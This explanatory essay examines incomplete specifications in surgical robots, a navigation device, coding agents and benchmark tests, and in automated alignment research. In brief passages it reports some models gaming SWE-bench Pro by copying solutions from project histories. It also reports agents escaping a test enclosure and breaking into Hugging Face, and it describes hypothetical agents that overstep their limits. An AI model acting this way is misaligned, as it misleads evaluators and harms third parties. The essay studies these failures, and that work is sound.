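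Surgeons also seem to reach the critical view much less often than they should. *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* examined surgical videos from Sichuan, China. An AI system scored the videos, and expert surgeons corrected the scores. Surgeons achieved the view in 18 of 99 operations without inflammation and 6 of 61 with it, excluding operations in which the surgeon went straight to a fallback. Of the 105 surgeons with valid questionnaire answers, 85 understood the basic idea, but only five knew all three criteria without error.

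Written records are a doubtful substitute for video. *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety* used surgeons' own notes and found that the view was achieved more often by surgeons who do not specialise in the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The paper acknowledges that this may reflect how they write their notes rather than how they operate. None of the patients had a bile duct injury, so the study couldn't test the notes against outcomes.

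This limits what a robot can learn from recordings of ordinary operations. In the Sichuan videos, surgeons went on without the critical view about 85% of the time. A robot that copied them would learn to do the same, even though surgeons think they ought to meet the criteria for that view first. Most of those operations presumably ended well, so learning from the outcomes wouldn't correct the habit.

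An automatic check for the critical view that is trained on one surgeon's scores will learn that surgeon's idea of a cleared triangle, and a second surgeon will often disagree with it. Developers could have several surgeons score each video and let the robot clip only when nearly all of them would. This would make wrong approvals rarer but wrong refusals more common. Refusals also carry risk, because further dissection can injure the patient, especially when the tissue is inflamed.

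### A robot that learned from demonstrations

Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to do the clipping and cutting. Their system, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), controls a research version of the da Vinci robot. SRT-H learned by copying people, whereas STAR sewed bowel according to rules engineers wrote.

SRT-H consists of two policies. A policy is a rule, in this case a neural network, that determines a system's next action from what it observes. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the two policies work together as follows.

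1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy receives the five most recent images from the camera inside the body.
2. It produces a task instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube".
3. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a flag that marks whether a correction is necessary.
4. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the task instruction if it is off. It combines this with the camera images, including those from cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement.

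Because the instructions are in words, a surgeon can read what the robot is about to do and can override it by speaking.

The training data came from 34 pig gallbladders, outside the body but still attached to their livers. Hansen and colleagues, who include most of the same team, collected about 13,200 normal demonstrations and 5,200 recoveries. In a recovery, the person at the console started with an instrument in a bad position, as if something had gone wrong, and then corrected it. Two research assistants did all the recording. A surgical resident had trained them, but neither was a clinician. One of them produced about 94% of the demonstrations.

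The researchers divided the work into 17 tasks. In the first, the robot grasps the gallbladder. In the next eight, it puts three clips on the left tube and cuts between the second and third, returning to its starting position after each clip and after the cut so that somebody can load a clip or change the tool. The last eight tasks repeat this on the right tube.

To get hundreds of demonstrations from one organ, the assistants mostly used clips that didn't latch and stopped before the scissors closed. They made a real cut only in the last repetition. The team later added the closing of the blades to the recorded movements from the earlier repetitions.

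### What people settled beforehand

People made the operation's central decision before each demonstration began. They dissected each organ until it showed the critical view of safety. They rejected about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or split into branches, and kept only those with two separable tubes. A third robot arm held the organ almost upright.

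The instructions could therefore refer to the "left tube", which Hansen and colleagues describe as "typically the cystic duct". Identifying a tube by its position works well as long as somebody selects and arranges the organs, but a patient's gallbladder may be among the 10%.

The checks on the robot's work can contain the same substitution. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a project on evaluating surgical robots automatically, sets out criteria for success at these tasks. The clip applier must close around the left tube, and the clip must stay on when the applier reopens. The scissors must later cut between the second and third clips. The criteria label the left tube as the cystic duct in brackets but include no step to confirm this. If the wrong duct were on the left, a robot could clip and cut it and still meet every condition about clips and scissors.

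Dissection, the part of the operation that produces the critical view, is harder to automate. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) tested a robot on gallbladders outside the body. The robot pulled the gallbladder aside with one arm and moved the other to the border with the liver. It then made the cutting motion without dissecting any tissue, so that the test could be repeated.

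### Eight gallbladders

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 tasks on each one without a person correcting it, although people still loaded the clips and changed the tools. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reported that SRT-H also worked when the researchers moved its starting position or added dye that looked like blood.

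The robot corrected itself about six times per operation, according to Ukrainska Pravda. In examples that Kim and colleagues published, it missed the gallbladder when trying to grasp it, moved the clip applier past its target, and began to put a clip around both tubes. Each time, a corrective instruction moved the instrument back into place.

Such corrections matter a great deal in a long operation. A hypothetical robot that succeeded at each task 90% of the time and couldn't recover from a failure would have about a 17% chance (0.9¹⁷) of completing 17 tasks in a row. If it noticed every failure and a second attempt also worked 90% of the time, it would succeed at 99% of the tasks and have an 84% chance of completing all 17. The high-level policy chose the right task 97% of the time and the right corrective instruction only 70% of the time, but it issued a new instruction every three seconds,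 so it could soon replace a poor correction.

However, all 18 kinds of corrective instruction specify movements. They can bring a clip applier back to the left tube, but they don't establish whether that is the correct tube to clip.

Eight successes out of eight are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures fewer than three patients in a thousand, a team would need about 1,000 operations without an injury.

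In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments less, and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer. The team had altered the tools so they didn't clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same organs. The comparison therefore didn't measure the quality of the result.

Organs from dead pigs don't bleed or move with the breath. ZME Science reports that the robot also didn't have to deal with unexpected anatomy or fogged camera lenses, and that its wrist cameras are too bulky for the small openings of keyhole surgery. Hansen and colleagues don't describe any inflamed gallbladders, the kind in which surgeons in the Sichuan study reached the critical view least often. Axel Krieger, the engineer who leads the work at Johns Hopkins, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could take over at any time. To stop the robot from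 clipping the wrong tube, the surgeon would still have to identify the tubes correctly.

### Live animals

A surgical robot running a learned policy has since operated on live animals, though to remove the appendix rather than the gallbladder. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix from four live rabbits. They trained a policy on the demonstrations and tested it on four other rabbits. It completed the operation in three, including the final cut with an electrically heated instrument. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped it before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the one-week observation period.

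The policy was in control for 15 to 34 seconds per animal. The surgeon placed the instruments beforehand and pressed a key to mark the start of each phase, such as lifting or cutting. By marking the phases, the surgeon did the job that the high-level policy does in SRT-H. Software was meant to recognise the phases from the video, but its labels matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time.

Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy meant to operate on live tissue must be trained on it, because earlier training on dead rabbits gave little or no advantage once the team had enough recordings from live ones. This result doesn't show how a policy trained only on dead tissue, such as SRT-H, would perform in a living body.

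UC San Diego announced that surgeons have also removed a gallbladder in live surgery with a humanoid robot. The surgeons controlled the robot's movements throughout, so they still decided which tubes to cut.

### Many policies fit the same demonstrations

Demonstrations, like any set of examples, don't cover every case. In SRT-H's training data, the cystic duct was almost always the tube on the left. A policy that clips whatever is on the left would fit those demonstrations as well as one that identifies the duct. The two would behave differently only in a patient whose tubes were reversed. Another 18,000 demonstrations on organs chosen in the same way wouldn't help. The team would need examples from the organs it rejected, including some where the right action is to stop.

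*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its name in the field. Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are examples set aside from the same source as the training data. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

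In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained the same kind of network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers that started the training. The models did about equally well on held-out photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Developers could not have used the usual test to decide which model to choose. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommended stress tests, which check a model on the conditions it will have to handle.

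Yee and colleagues ran into a more severe version of the problem while choosing a design for their rabbit policy. The policy included an image network already trained on a large collection of ordinary images, and they could either freeze this network or retrain its last few blocks on the surgical demonstrations. They tried each version 16 times in a simulator. An attempt failed if the instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from the point where it entered the body, which could happen if the robot pushed too hard.

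| Blocks retrained | Error on held-out demonstrations | Attempts with a safety violation | Attempts that reached and gripped the tissue safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 1 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 2 | 0.146 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 9 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 11 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

As the network adapted more to the demonstrations, it predicted the surgeon's movements better but became more dangerous. A developer who picked the version with the lowest error would have chosen the least safe of the five. Neighbouring rows differ by too few attempts to mean much, but the difference between the first and last rows is very unlikely to be due to chance. The simulated tissue only approximated real tissue.

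One likely reason is that held-out demonstrations contain only situations the surgeon got into. A robot acting on its own makes small errors, which lead it into situations the surgeon never demonstrated, where a good prediction score doesn't guarantee that it will act correctly. The recovery demonstrations for SRT-H cover some of these situations.

Yee and colleagues selected the design that most often gripped the tissue without a violation, which was the one with a single retrained block. Counting violations alone would have been a poor way to choose, because a robot that does nothing never commits one. A large general model for medical robots had only two violations in 16 attempts, but it never closed the robot's jaws on the tissue. The selected design then ran for about 18 minutes on a dead rabbit with no violations.

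The researchers also had to hide some information from the policy. When it could observe how far the instrument's jaws were open, it learned to keep closing jaws that were already closing. That pattern holds in nearly every demonstration, but it doesn't help the policy decide when to start closing the jaws.

### Injuries alleged after AI was added to a navigation device

SRT-H and the rabbit robot are experimental, but surgeons already use AI in devices that guide them. The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system would use machine learning. Reuters investigated what happened next, and Tuoi Tre News carried its report, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

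In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. From then until late 2025, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured. In most of the injury reports, the system had allegedly given surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. The FDA has not confirmed the reports. They may be incomplete, several may concern the same incident, and they aren't intended to establish causes.

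Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations by the same surgeon, in 2022 and 2023, have sued in Texas. They allege that the system misled the surgeon and that each of them suffered damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. One suit claims that the device was arguably safer before AI was added. It also claims that Acclarent set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology and ignored a warning from the surgeon, who was a paid consultant to the company. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

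Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and either the system or its AI.

The increase in reports is large enough to justify an investigation, but it can't settle the dispute. If surgeons used the device much more often after 2021, reports would have risen even if each operation was as safe as before. A fair comparison would need the number of operations with each version.

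It is also unclear which part of the system would be at fault. According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. Incorrect tracking would be a failure of perception. But if the tracking was correct and the software drew a path too close to an artery, the definition of a "valid" path may have lacked a requirement.

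The alleged 80% target would be a poor specification even if the system met it, because it doesn't limit how inaccurate the other 20% may be or where in the head those errors may occur. An error of a few millimetres matters much more beside the carotid artery than in the middle of a sinus.

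## Coding agents, incomplete requests and faulty tests

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read a project's files, edit them and run commands. It receives a request in ordinary language and may work through dozens of steps before it returns a result. Code is relatively easy to check, because a computer can run hundreds of tests on it in minutes. But the person making the request may leave out something they want, and the code may pass the tests even though they would reject it.

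Much of the research on both problems uses SWE-bench, a collection of tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The agent receives the issue and the project's code from that time, and must write a patch, a set of code changes. Tests that the agent can't see then check the patch. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators had screened for clear descriptions and valid tests.

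### Taking information out of a task

Since annotators judged those 500 issues complete enough to solve, researchers can delete information from them and measure how much worse agents do. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, had the language model GPT-4o rewrite each issue as a short summary that kept the technical terms but lost most of the detail, such as code samples and error messages. They tested agents in three settings:

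- **Full.** The agent got the original issue.
- **Hidden.** The agent got only the summary and could not ask anything.
- **Interaction.** The agent got the summary and had to put questions to a simulated user. This was GPT-4o again, with access to the full issue and to a list of the files that needed changing. If neither contained the answer, it replied that it didn't have that information.

Every model solved significantly more tasks when it had to ask questions than when it couldn't, but significantly fewer than when it had the full issue. The largest relative gain from asking was 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score by asking, while two older open models, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59% and 54%.

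The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about four questions per task, mostly about things they could not find in the code. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and got only slightly more information. When the simulated user told it which files to change, Qwen often searched the code for them anyway.

The experiment probably overstates both how much incomplete issues hurt agents' performance and how much asking the user questions helps. Real incomplete issues usually contain more code and error messages than these summaries did, and a simulated user is more patient than most people.

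In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information more selectively. They studied 112 issues that SWE-bench annotators had rated as badly under-specified, and sorted the missing information into six categories: error details, implementation details, expected behaviour, steps to reproduce the problem, software versions, and outside references. They then used GPT-5 to rewrite each of the 500 Verified issues three times, leaving out a different selection of categories each time. An agent running on the open model Seed OSS 36B solved 23.7% of the tasks on a random sample of 700 rewrites, compared with 43.8% with the original issues.

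To compare the categories, they trained a model to predict success from the categories present in an issue. They then calculated Shapley values, which average a factor's effect on the prediction over the possible combinations of the other factors. Details of the error mattered most, with a value of 0.18, followed by details of the implementation at 0.10 and expected behaviour at 0.06. An error report often names the file and line where the program crashed, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is tentative. Success here means passing the tests, and a description of what the user expected might matter more if users judged the results.

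The drop was much larger in a third experiment. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three defective versions of each of 750 short programming exercises. One left out the goal, one left out technical conditions, and one replaced a precise term with a vague one, such as "clean up". GPT-4o solved 89% of clarified exercises but only 9% of defective ones. It did worst on those with vague terms, solving 6.7%.

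The two results probably differ because an agent working on a real project can read the existing code and documentation, where it can find some of the details the user left out. A programming exercise has no such material, so information missing from its description can't be found elsewhere.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

Agents in the Interaction setting asked questions because their instructions required them to. Without such an instruction, they almost never asked, even when the summary was very vague. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each agent either a full issue or a summary. A neutral instruction said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one said that asking was critical to success.

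| Model | Ignored a gap (neutral) | Asked needlessly (neutral) | Ignored a gap (strong) | Asked needlessly (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

The stronger instruction reduced both kinds of error only for Claude Sonnet 4. In response to it, Llama asked about nearly everything and DeepSeek, strangely, asked less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, though it solves about as many ordinary SWE-bench tasks as Claude Sonnet 4, so skill at programming doesn't guarantee that a model will notice gaps. The experiment counted only questions from the first three turns, which may be unfair to agents that explore before they ask.

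Li and colleagues told eleven agents to seek clarification and let them talk to a scripted user. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical conditions, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each. Two coding tools, Aider and Codex, both ran on GPT-5, but Aider recovered 40% and Codex 75%. This suggests that the software around a model affects whether an agent asks the right questions.

The newest models in these experiments date from 2025. The improvement from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4 gives some reason to expect that later models notice more, but Qwen's result shows that a newer model won't necessarily do so.

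### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take up the user's time, so an agent that asks about everything is a nuisance. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess about a requirement is wrong, *L* the time needed to repair the damage if it is, *c* the time the user spends on the question, and *q* the chance that the question produces a usable answer. Asking saves *q* × *p* × *L* on average, and is worthwhile if that exceeds *c*.

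Suppose a wrong guess costs an hour, the guess is wrong 20% of the time, and a question costs three minutes. If the user can always answer, asking saves 12 minutes. But users often can't. In *Asking What Matters*, only 37% of GPT-5's questions asked for something that was in the full issue and missing from the rewritten one. The rest asked about details already stated, or about things a user would be unlikely to know, such as the internal workings of the program. With *q* at 0.37, the saving shrinks considerably:

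| Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Average saving from asking | Worth three minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 hour | 4.4 min | Yes |
| 10% | 1 hour | 2.2 min | No |
| 0.5% | 40 hours | 4.4 min | Yes |

The last row could describe an agent about to delete a folder nobody has backed up. It should ask even if it is 99.5% sure. If the user can easily reverse a choice, the agent should usually guess and mention the guess.

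An agent has to estimate *p* to use this rule, and one that hasn't noticed a gap will in effect set *p* to zero. The rule also assumes that the answers are right, but a wrong "No" led a Waymo car to pass a school bus that was loading.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained a small model, Clariti, to ask better questions. They rewarded questions that sought new information, fit the particular issue, could be answered from the full issue, and concerned the categories with high Shapley values. These four criteria were proxies for whether the questions led an agent to solve the task, which would have taken too much compute to test for every set of questions.

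The order of the four checks mattered, because a model can game most of them separately. For example, if an issue says that a build fails with exit code 1, the model can ask for the exit code, which the user is certain to know. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore checked for repetition first, and gave no reward to a set of questions with too many repetitions, however answerable the questions were.

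They compared Clariti with two versions of GPT-5 on 250 incomplete issues. The same agent wrote the code each time.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Clariti, trained without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| None, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

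Clariti led GPT-5 by only three tasks out of 250, which is effectively a tie, but it asked about 40% fewer questions. Nearly all the benefit disappeared without the reward for answerable questions. A bad question therefore seems to do more harm than wasting three minutes, perhaps because useless exchanges distract the agent that reads them. On one issue where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, Clariti asked none.

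### Requirements that a model guesses

Models also correctly guess much of what their instructions leave out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) that each stated ten of the 20 requirements, then checked the model's output against all 20.

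Leaving a requirement out reduced compliance by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This happened for 71% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 23% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

Stronger models guess more of the requirements that a prompt leaves unstated. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of them, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 70B. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 made up for missing details by searching the code at length and trying several solutions. Qwen 3 Coder relied on knowledge from its training, which may have included memory of the well-known projects used in the test.

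Many failures also have little to do with the request. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed an agent's attempts at 45,769 tasks. Project size and the number of separate places that needed changing predicted most of the agent's success. The wording of the request was a noticeable factor only in tasks of middling difficulty. However, they measured wording by features such as sentence length and unclear pronouns, so a short, grammatical request can score well even if it omits the most important requirement.

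Another drawback of relying on a model's guesses is that they change when the model does. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. Between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. A developer who hadn't written that requirement down probably wouldn't have had a test for it either.

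Long lists of requirements also cause failures, so stating everything doesn't fully solve the problem of incomplete instructions. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, so it broke nearly three per answer. Some requirements conflicted, but compliance with others fell without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. Newer models may handle longer lists.

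Yang and colleagues therefore had an algorithm choose which requirements to state. It tended to drop those the model met anyway. The resulting prompts were more than 40% shorter, and Llama 3.3 met 3.8% more of the requirements. A developer who does this still depends on the model's default behavior for everything the prompt omits, so Yang and colleagues advise testing all the requirements, including the unstated ones, after each update.

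Researchers disagree on whether guessing is good behaviour. Yang and colleagues counted a correct guess as a success. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) classify acting on a user's presumed intentions as a form of hallucination if it goes beyond the stated task. If an agent tidies a neighbouring file while fixing a bug, the first team could credit it for a correct guess, while the second could count the tidying as a hallucination.

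### A patch that passes and is wrong

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, SWE-bench grades a patch with two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the patch has fixed the problem. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the patch hasn't broken other features.

Suppose an online shop's software has a function, `average`, that adds up a product's star ratings and divides by how many there are. Somebody reports that the product page crashes if a product has no ratings yet, because the function then divides by zero. An agent adds a line that returns 0 when the list is empty. The patch passes two tests, one checking that `average([])` no longer crashes and another checking that `average([4, 5])` is still 4.5.

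The rest of the shop's software now treats a new product as if customers had rated it zero. The product page shows zero stars, and a weekly program that withdraws everything rated below two stars removes each new product shortly after it goes on sale. The person who wrote the report and the person who wrote the tests both left out the requirement to distinguish "no ratings" from "a rating of zero", because nobody at the shop would confuse the two.

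Tests can also fail correct work. Suppose the shop's own programmer fixed the bug by adding a function called `safe_average`, which returns `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. If a benchmark reuses the shop's tests, they will require a function with that name, even though the name wasn't in the report.

| Patch | Loose test: `average([])` doesn't crash | Strict test: `safe_average([])` returns `None` | Would the shop accept it? |
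|---|---|---|---|
| `average` returns 0 | Passes | Fails | No |
| `average` returns `None`, and the page says "not yet rated" | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| The shop's own fix, which also keeps `average` from crashing | Passes | Passes | Yes |

A test suite is a specification, and like the instruction to clear the table, it can be both too loose and too strict. Neither the loose test nor the strict one distinguishes the first patch from the second. A better test would check what the shop does with an unrated product and ignore the names of its functions, but someone has to think of that case before writing the test.

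### The audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. According to Theory Delta, an online guide for developers, 35.5% had tests that required details the issue never gave, such as a function name, and 18.8% had tests for features the issue didn't describe.

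OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because models did badly on them, so the percentage doesn't apply to the other 362. Even if all of those were sound, 16% of the whole set would be flawed, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%. That estimate was based partly on the original fixes having been accepted by maintainers, the people who run a project. This is good evidence that the original fix was right, but weaker evidence that a different correct fix would pass the tests.

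OpenAI also found that the leading models could reproduce some of the original human fixes, evidently because the fixes were in their training data. This worsens the problem with strict tests, because a model that has memorized the shop's fix will also reproduce the name `safe_average` and pass a test that a more careful programmer would fail. Its higher score may therefore reflect memorization.

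OpenAI recommended that researchers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection from the company Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes its public part as 731 tasks in four programming languages. Within eight months, the best pass rate on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this collection too. In *Separating signal from noise*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The faults included tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

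These two numbers are hard to reconcile if "broken" means impossible. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 75 of them came from broken tasks. Some of those tasks may have loose tests, and models may have guessed what other tasks required. Some models may also have cheated. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own change histories. This is specification gaming, since the tests check only whether the code works, not where it came from.

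OpenAI produced both estimates and sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has a motive to blame the tests for its models' failures. But it had created one of the benchmarks and endorsed the other, so with each audit it contradicted its own earlier judgement. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who independently audited the entire public collection, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That is lower than OpenAI's figure but still large enough to distort a ranking of models that score within a few points of each other.

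Audits that start from failures are better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too loose, because wrong code that passes leaves no failure to investigate. Al-Haque and Johnson cite two studies that looked for such code in the original SWE-bench. When the studies excluded solutions that had leaked into the issue text and patches that passed only because of weak tests, success rates fell by more than half.

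### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Another way to find wrong code that passes the tests is to ask the project's maintainers to review it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, took this approach in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, meaning add it to the project's official code, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

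The maintainers' merge rates were only a third to a half of the pass rates. But METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers would have merged only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

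METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else, as in the shop example. Many worked but were badly written, such as by being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Those conventions are a good example of an unstated requirement, since regular contributors learn them by reading the code and having their early patches sent back. The models have improved. Claude Opus 4 produced many patches that were faulty only in code quality, on tasks where its predecessor had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Claude models.

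METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their patches after a review, and better instructions might have removed many of the faults. The comparison favoured the models in one way, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although they would normally require them. However, the maintainers had no automatic checks to help them and may have recognised some of the old human patches.

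The study also offers a small check on OpenAI's claim that tests reject correct work. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because most failed patches are wrong even on tasks with flawed tests, and a maintainer may turn down a working patch for being badly written.

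In an earlier, smaller study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's patches on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR connects the gap between test results and reviewers' judgments to its early 2025 finding that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The slowdown is less surprising if much of that code needed rewriting before anyone could merge it.

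### The genie coefficient

An agent can do what it was asked by fixing a bug through deleting the feature it affects, or by getting a concert ticket through flooding the seller with fake buyers. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose measuring how often agents behave like this. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. The genie coefficient would measure the gap between what a user asked for, as a reasonable person would understand it, and what the agent did.

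Schneier and Raghavan describe two kinds of genie. A Dionysus, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, reads the request too literally and returns the wrong thing, for instance by buying a coffee plantation when asked for a coffee. A golem delivers the right thing but does harm in the process, for instance by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. They don't count ordinary mistakes, such as reporting the second quarter's sales instead of the third's, or cases in which an outsider tricks the agent.

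They argue that the risk has grown because agents now act for long periods without checking back. They cite the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to find the cause of a stray scroll bar. Fable opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the bug and set up a local web server to collect measurements, and it found the bug. Willison called it "relentlessly proactive". Nothing in this account did any harm, and some users would be delighted, which suggests that such behaviour is hard to score.

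The proposed benchmark would give agents tasks that each include a tempting option that satisfies the literal request but that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would have no honest solution. Testers would run the same model in different software that allows it more or less freedom to act, and would weight each failure by the harm it could do. They would also have to measure whether the agent completes the task, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything or asks the user too many questions would get a perfect score.

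Schneier and Raghavan have not yet offered measurements or a formula for the genie coefficient. The Gini coefficient measures income, which has a natural unit, and its zero is perfect equality, which is easy to define. A genie coefficient has no equally clear zero, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have understood, and reasonable people differ. METR's reviewers, for example, would have rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. A genie benchmark would need a similar human baseline to separate the agent's misreadings from disagreement among the judges.

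Choosing the weights is also difficult. Suppose one agent makes ten blunders that cost £5 each, and another makes a single blunder that costs £5,000. The second agent does better on a simple count, but worse once blunders are weighted by cost. There is no standard figure for damage such as a leaked password, so testers would have to set a price themselves, and they might have to do so separately for programming, law and medicine.

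The tests can be dangerous, since an agent can misbehave only if it has real tools and the freedom to use them. Schneier and Raghavan want to run the tests in isolated copies of real systems. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that the isolation may fail, and cited an incident reported that week. OpenAI's agents had escaped from their enclosure during a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

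## Automating alignment research

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend. They often can't agree on what a correct result would look like, whereas programmers usually agree on what a working program should do, even if they sometimes write faulty tests. The researchers disagree about which methods will work on systems more capable than people, and they can't safely find out by building such a system and observing it. Many AI companies still plan to hand much of this research to AI agents, which are faster and far more numerous than human researchers.

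The worry about automating alignment research is that people would be delegating it because they don't know how to do it themselves. They can't write down the right answer in advance, so they have to judge what the agents send back. Agents trained on those judgements will learn to produce work that the judges approve of. That work will be good where the judges are reliable, but where they aren't, it may be persuasive and contain a mistake that nobody notices until someone has relied on it.

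### The client and the expert

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) wrote that people who would delegate alignment research to an AI are like a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

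Wentworth argued that the client's ignorance is the main bottleneck, so a more capable expert won't help much. She doesn't know which questions to ask, can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud, and may accept a bad result without realising it. People normally improve a procedure by noticing and fixing mistakes, which is impossible if they don't know that anything went wrong.

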